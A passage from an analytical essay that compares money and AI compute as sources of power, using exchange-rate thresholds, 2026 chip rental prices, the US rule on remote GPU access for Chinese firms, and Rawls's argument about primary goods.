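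## Compute and money

A company with $2 million can normally do everything that a company with $1 million can do, because it can ignore the second million or give it away. If the owner can freely discard any surplus, having more of a resource is at least as good for every goal and better for some, so it dominates having less. Money is harder to compare with compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute is better for training a model and worse for hiring a lawyer. Which one gives its owner more power can depend on how the goals are weighted, unless the owner can easily exchange one for the other.

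### When having more is worse

If an agent can discard surplus money or compute, having more does it no harm, but may not help it either. Someone who wants a cup of tea and can already pay for it gains nothing from another million dollars. Tarsney shows that an agent will accept a small enough risk to get more if the extra amount helps with its goal, but has no reason to accept any risk if it doesn't. He acknowledges that more money or compute would help with every goal only in an idealised case.

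A surplus can also do harm. One of the drawbacks Gallow mentions is that choosing from a larger menu takes more time, which can make it rational to prefer a curated list. Suppose an agent with independent uniform goals loses 0.01 for each option it examines. The best of nine options averages 0.90, and the agent loses 0.09 examining them, which leaves 0.81. The best of 99 options averages 0.99, but the agent loses 0.99 examining them all, so its average net gain is zero.

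The agent could avoid most of this loss by examining any nine of the 99 options and ignoring the rest, which would again leave 0.81. The larger menu is therefore worse only if the agent can't ignore the added options, or if they make something useful harder to find. For example, a viewer given a catalogue of 99 films without a critic's list of the best nine has more films to choose from but doesn't know which ones the critic picked.

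Gallow's other drawback, resentment from people with smaller menus, is harder to avoid by ignoring the surplus, because people may resent options the owner never uses. Suppose a windfall raises a villager's score from 0.6 to 0.7 on her private goals but lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 on goals that need her neighbours' goodwill. The windfall makes her less powerful if the goals that need goodwill have more than a third of the weight. If she could give the money away before anyone heard about it, the windfall would not reduce her power.

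Some surpluses bring obligations. A company that borrowed to buy chips still owes the money if it throws the chips away. Other surpluses conflict with a goal as soon as someone owns them. A monk who has vowed never to own anything can keep his vow by declining an inheritance, but not by accepting it and then giving it away.

Getting more of a resource usually uses up something else. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. A young person with modest savings has less money but more time than an old person with a fortune, so neither position dominates the other.

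### Exchanging money for compute

Suppose one position consists of money and another of compute. Let x be the weight on compute-heavy goals, such as training a large model, with the rest on ordinary goals, such as opening an office. Money scores 1 on ordinary goals but only a on compute-heavy ones, because its owner has to buy or rent chips first. Compute scores 1 on compute-heavy goals and b on ordinary ones, because its owner has to sell it or rent it out. The calculation is the same as for mining chips and graphics processors, with a and b in place of the resale rates, so compute is more powerful when

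x/(1 − x) > (1 − b)/(1 − a)

| a | b | Threshold weight on compute-heavy goals | Money's largest possible lead | Compute's largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 87.5% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses from exchange, 1 − a and 1 − b. When both losses shrink from 0.7 to 0.01, the threshold stays at 50 percent, but neither position can lead by more than 0.01. Easier exchange makes reversals smaller, but they become impossible only when one of the losses falls to zero. If a is 1 and b is less than 1, for example, money dominates.

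### Buying prices and selling prices

The values of a and b are connected because they depend on the prices at which chips can be bought and sold. Suppose we compare various amounts of cash with a stock of chips that costs $1 million to buy but would sell for only $810,000.

Cash of $1 million or more dominates the chips, because its holder can either buy the same chips or spend more on ordinary goals than selling the chips would bring. The chips dominate cash of $810,000 or less, because their owner can sell them for at least that much. Changing the weights can reverse the order only if the cash is between these two amounts.

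If results are proportional to spending, a and b are both 0.9, because $900,000 buys 90 percent of the chips and the chips sell for 90 percent of $900,000. The product of a and b always equals the selling price divided by the buying price, which is 0.81 here. If they were 0.3 and 0.9, for example, a seller would get only 27 percent of what a buyer pays.

Inside the range, a small difference in cash greatly changes how much weight compute-heavy goals need for the chips to be more powerful. The goals need more than 24 percent of the weight against $850,000 and more than 75 percent against $950,000. If the chips sold for $980,000, the range would be only $20,000 wide. The limits of the range don't depend on how we scale the goals, but the weight thresholds within it do.

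Large holdings probably have a wider range, since selling thousands of chips at once lowers their price and buying thousands raises it. Delays also widen the range. If a buyer gets her chips nine months after paying and discounts each month by γ = 0.97, a falls from 0.9 to 0.68. With b still at 0.9, the threshold falls from 50 to 24 percent. Similarly, an owner who has leased out her chips for two years can't use them for a compute-heavy goal that comes up this year.

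### What compute cost in 2026

Renting a B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on 24 November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) cites these figures from Liquid Compute, a startup that is building an exchange for compute and says it tracks more than 200 data centre companies.

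Someone who set aside $4.55 in November 2025 to rent a B300 a year later could then afford only 0.63 of an hour, even though the cost of a given piece of AI work was falling. Someone who had instead prepaid $4.55 for an hour to be used in November 2026 could use the full hour or, if she could resell it at two thirds of the going price, get $4.79. Prepaying therefore turned out better than holding cash for every goal. Anyone who prepaid $7.72 for an hour at the end of October 2026 would have done better to keep the cash, whatever the goal, because it bought 1.07 hours four weeks later.

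Nobody could be sure of these price changes in advance. Each holding is better for some combinations of goal and price, so until the price is known, the ranking also depends on a forecast.

The hourly price also gives a rough idea of b for someone who owns chips outright. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices in China of up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the US price, which suggests a US price of about $600,000. A server usually holds eight chips, so at $7.19 per chip per hour, renting it out continuously for six months would bring in about $250,000, or roughly 40 percent of the US price. Assuming the owner could then resell it for half its purchase price, she would recover about 90 percent in total. That supports a b of around 0.9 before the cost of electricity and staff, but only for someone who can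 wait six months and find customers for every hour.

### The US rule on remote access

US export controls had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies rented chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the export controls.

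The rule took effect on 19 November. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provided such compute have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US.

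"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

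Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported ten days earlier that Nvidia had itself set its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. After the rule, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

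For a Chinese company, these measures lower a, because money buys less compute. They also move the threshold weight at which compute becomes more powerful than money. They don't cause a reversal in the sense used here, because the company's position has changed along with what its money can buy.

The Chinese lab Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), that interval could grow to a year or longer if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute. If we measure success by releases per year, the same budget would then achieve at most half as much. Halving a from 0.9 to 0.45, with b at 0.9, lowers the threshold from 50 to 15 percent.

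This may understate the effect on money, because Moonshot would still have its staff and whatever chips it can use in China. If those alone could produce one release a year, its money would add nothing. However, the forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access.

Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, shows why we can't treat every delay as a measure of a. It missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model. One source said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new limits on compute could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model and said a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. Money spent on such research can partly replace chips, which raises a.

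The value of a also depends on how much compute a goal needs. A data centre can rent a few dozen chips to a Chinese company without coming near the threshold, if it has few other such customers. Suppose a is 0.9 for small projects and 0.2 for large training runs, and b is 0.9. If the two kinds of project share the compute-heavy weight equally, compute is more powerful when compute-heavy goals have more than 18 percent of the total weight. If small projects have nine tenths of the compute-heavy weight, that figure rises to 37 percent.

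### Two prices for the same chip

If companies could freely move compute between countries, prices should rise and fall together. But rents for B300s in China have risen by nearly 10 percent since mid-November, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), while the US price fell by 7 percent from the end of October. Compute in China thus became about 18 percent more expensive relative to the US. The head of Liquid Compute told The Business Times that Asian data centres with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it to US buyers. The rule probably explains only part of the fall in the US price, since he also said prices were already dropping in October.

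It is less clear how easily money buys a B300 server in China. The asking price is about $3 million, but 方 reports that dealers in Shenzhen say B300s have sold out and customers must settle for older chips. A week earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s had gone on sale after the rule. Dealers' quotes for smuggled goods are weak evidence of what buyers pay, and we can't infer anything about *a* from an asking price if there is no server to buy.

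Suppose a server that costs about $600,000 in the US costs $3 million in China. An owner in Shenzhen can probably sell it for far more than $600,000, so the server dominates that amount of cash. A Chinese company with $600,000 can afford only a fifth of a server, but it would be a mistake to put a = 0.2 into the formula, assume that b is 0.9, and conclude that the order depends on the weights.

The table assumes that the owner could sell it for $2 million, a figure invented for the example.

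| Cash compared with the server | a | b | More powerful position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million | 0.20 | 3.33 | The server, under every weighting |
| $2.1 million | 0.70 | 0.95 | The server, if compute-heavy goals have more than 14% of the weight |
| $2.5 million | 0.83 | 0.80 | The server, if they have more than 55% |
| $2.9 million | 0.97 | 0.69 | The server, if they have more than 90% |
| $3.5 million | 1.17 | 0.57 | The cash, under every weighting |

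Both limits depend on a willingness to trade in smuggled goods. If the owner could neither sell the server nor earn anything from it, even a small amount of cash would be better than the server for some goals. If the holder of the cash refused to buy a smuggled server and had no other way to get equivalent compute, no amount of cash would dominate the server. When neither will trade, changing the weights can reverse any comparison between the server and the cash.

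Some real holdings can be ranked without any of these prices. A lab with $1 billion and 10,000 chips dominates an otherwise identical lab with $900 million and 9,000 of the same chips, as long as discarding the surplus is free. A lab with more cash but fewer chips is safely ahead only if its extra cash would buy the missing chips. The two labs must also face the same rules, because a sum that buys a US company all the compute it needs may not do so for a Chinese company.

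### Rawls on all-purpose means

The idea that money is useful whatever a person wants has a long history in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it or what they will value. He argues that they would still want more "primary goods", including liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, because these are normally useful in any rational plan of life.

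Rawls recognises that some of these people may turn out not to want more wealth, perhaps for religious reasons. He answers that nobody has to accept a larger share. This is the argument from free disposal, and it makes a larger income dominate a smaller one for anyone who can decline the difference. Rawls has reason to want dominance instead of a high average because he thinks people in this situation should be wary of relying on probabilities.

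Thomas Nagel, one of two critics who replied in 1973, argued in *Rawls on Justice* that primary goods are not equally useful for every view of the good life. They serve many individual plans well but are less useful to someone who thinks people can live well only in a particular kind of society or with particular economic relations to one another. He concluded that Rawls's starting point favours individualistic ways of life.

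Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, describes a socialist who finds the good life in self-realisation through work. He needs some wealth but believes more than a modest amount would harm him. Rawls could tell him to refuse the extra money. That may be enough if he worries only about what he owns, but it doesn't help if he also needs other people to work and live differently.

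Suppose a rich commercial society scores 0.9 on goals that each person can pursue with her own money and 0.3 on goals that need a shared way of life. A poorer society organised around common work scores 0.6 on the first kind and 0.7 on the second. The richer society is the more powerful position for its members unless the goals that need a shared way of life have more than about 43 percent of the weight. A member of the richer society can't get the poorer society's 0.7 by giving away half her income, because her neighbours still live as before.

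A defender of Rawls can reply that communities need wealth too. A monastery has to buy land and repair its roof, and people who want to work in common can pool their savings to start a cooperative. Counting these uses of wealth raises the richer society's score on communal goals, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.5, which raises the threshold from 43 to 60 percent. It would remove the reversal only if members could use their wealth to build a community as good as the poorer society's. Some may be able to, but not those whose goal requires everyone to take part.

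Rawls also needs weights to compare different primary goods, such as income and authority at work. He suggests asking which combination of goods the least advantaged members of society would rationally prefer. He later changed the basis for his list of primary goods, justifying them as what people need as free and equal citizens. This justification is easier to defend than the claim that the goods help equally with every way of life, but it relies on a moral view about which needs should count.
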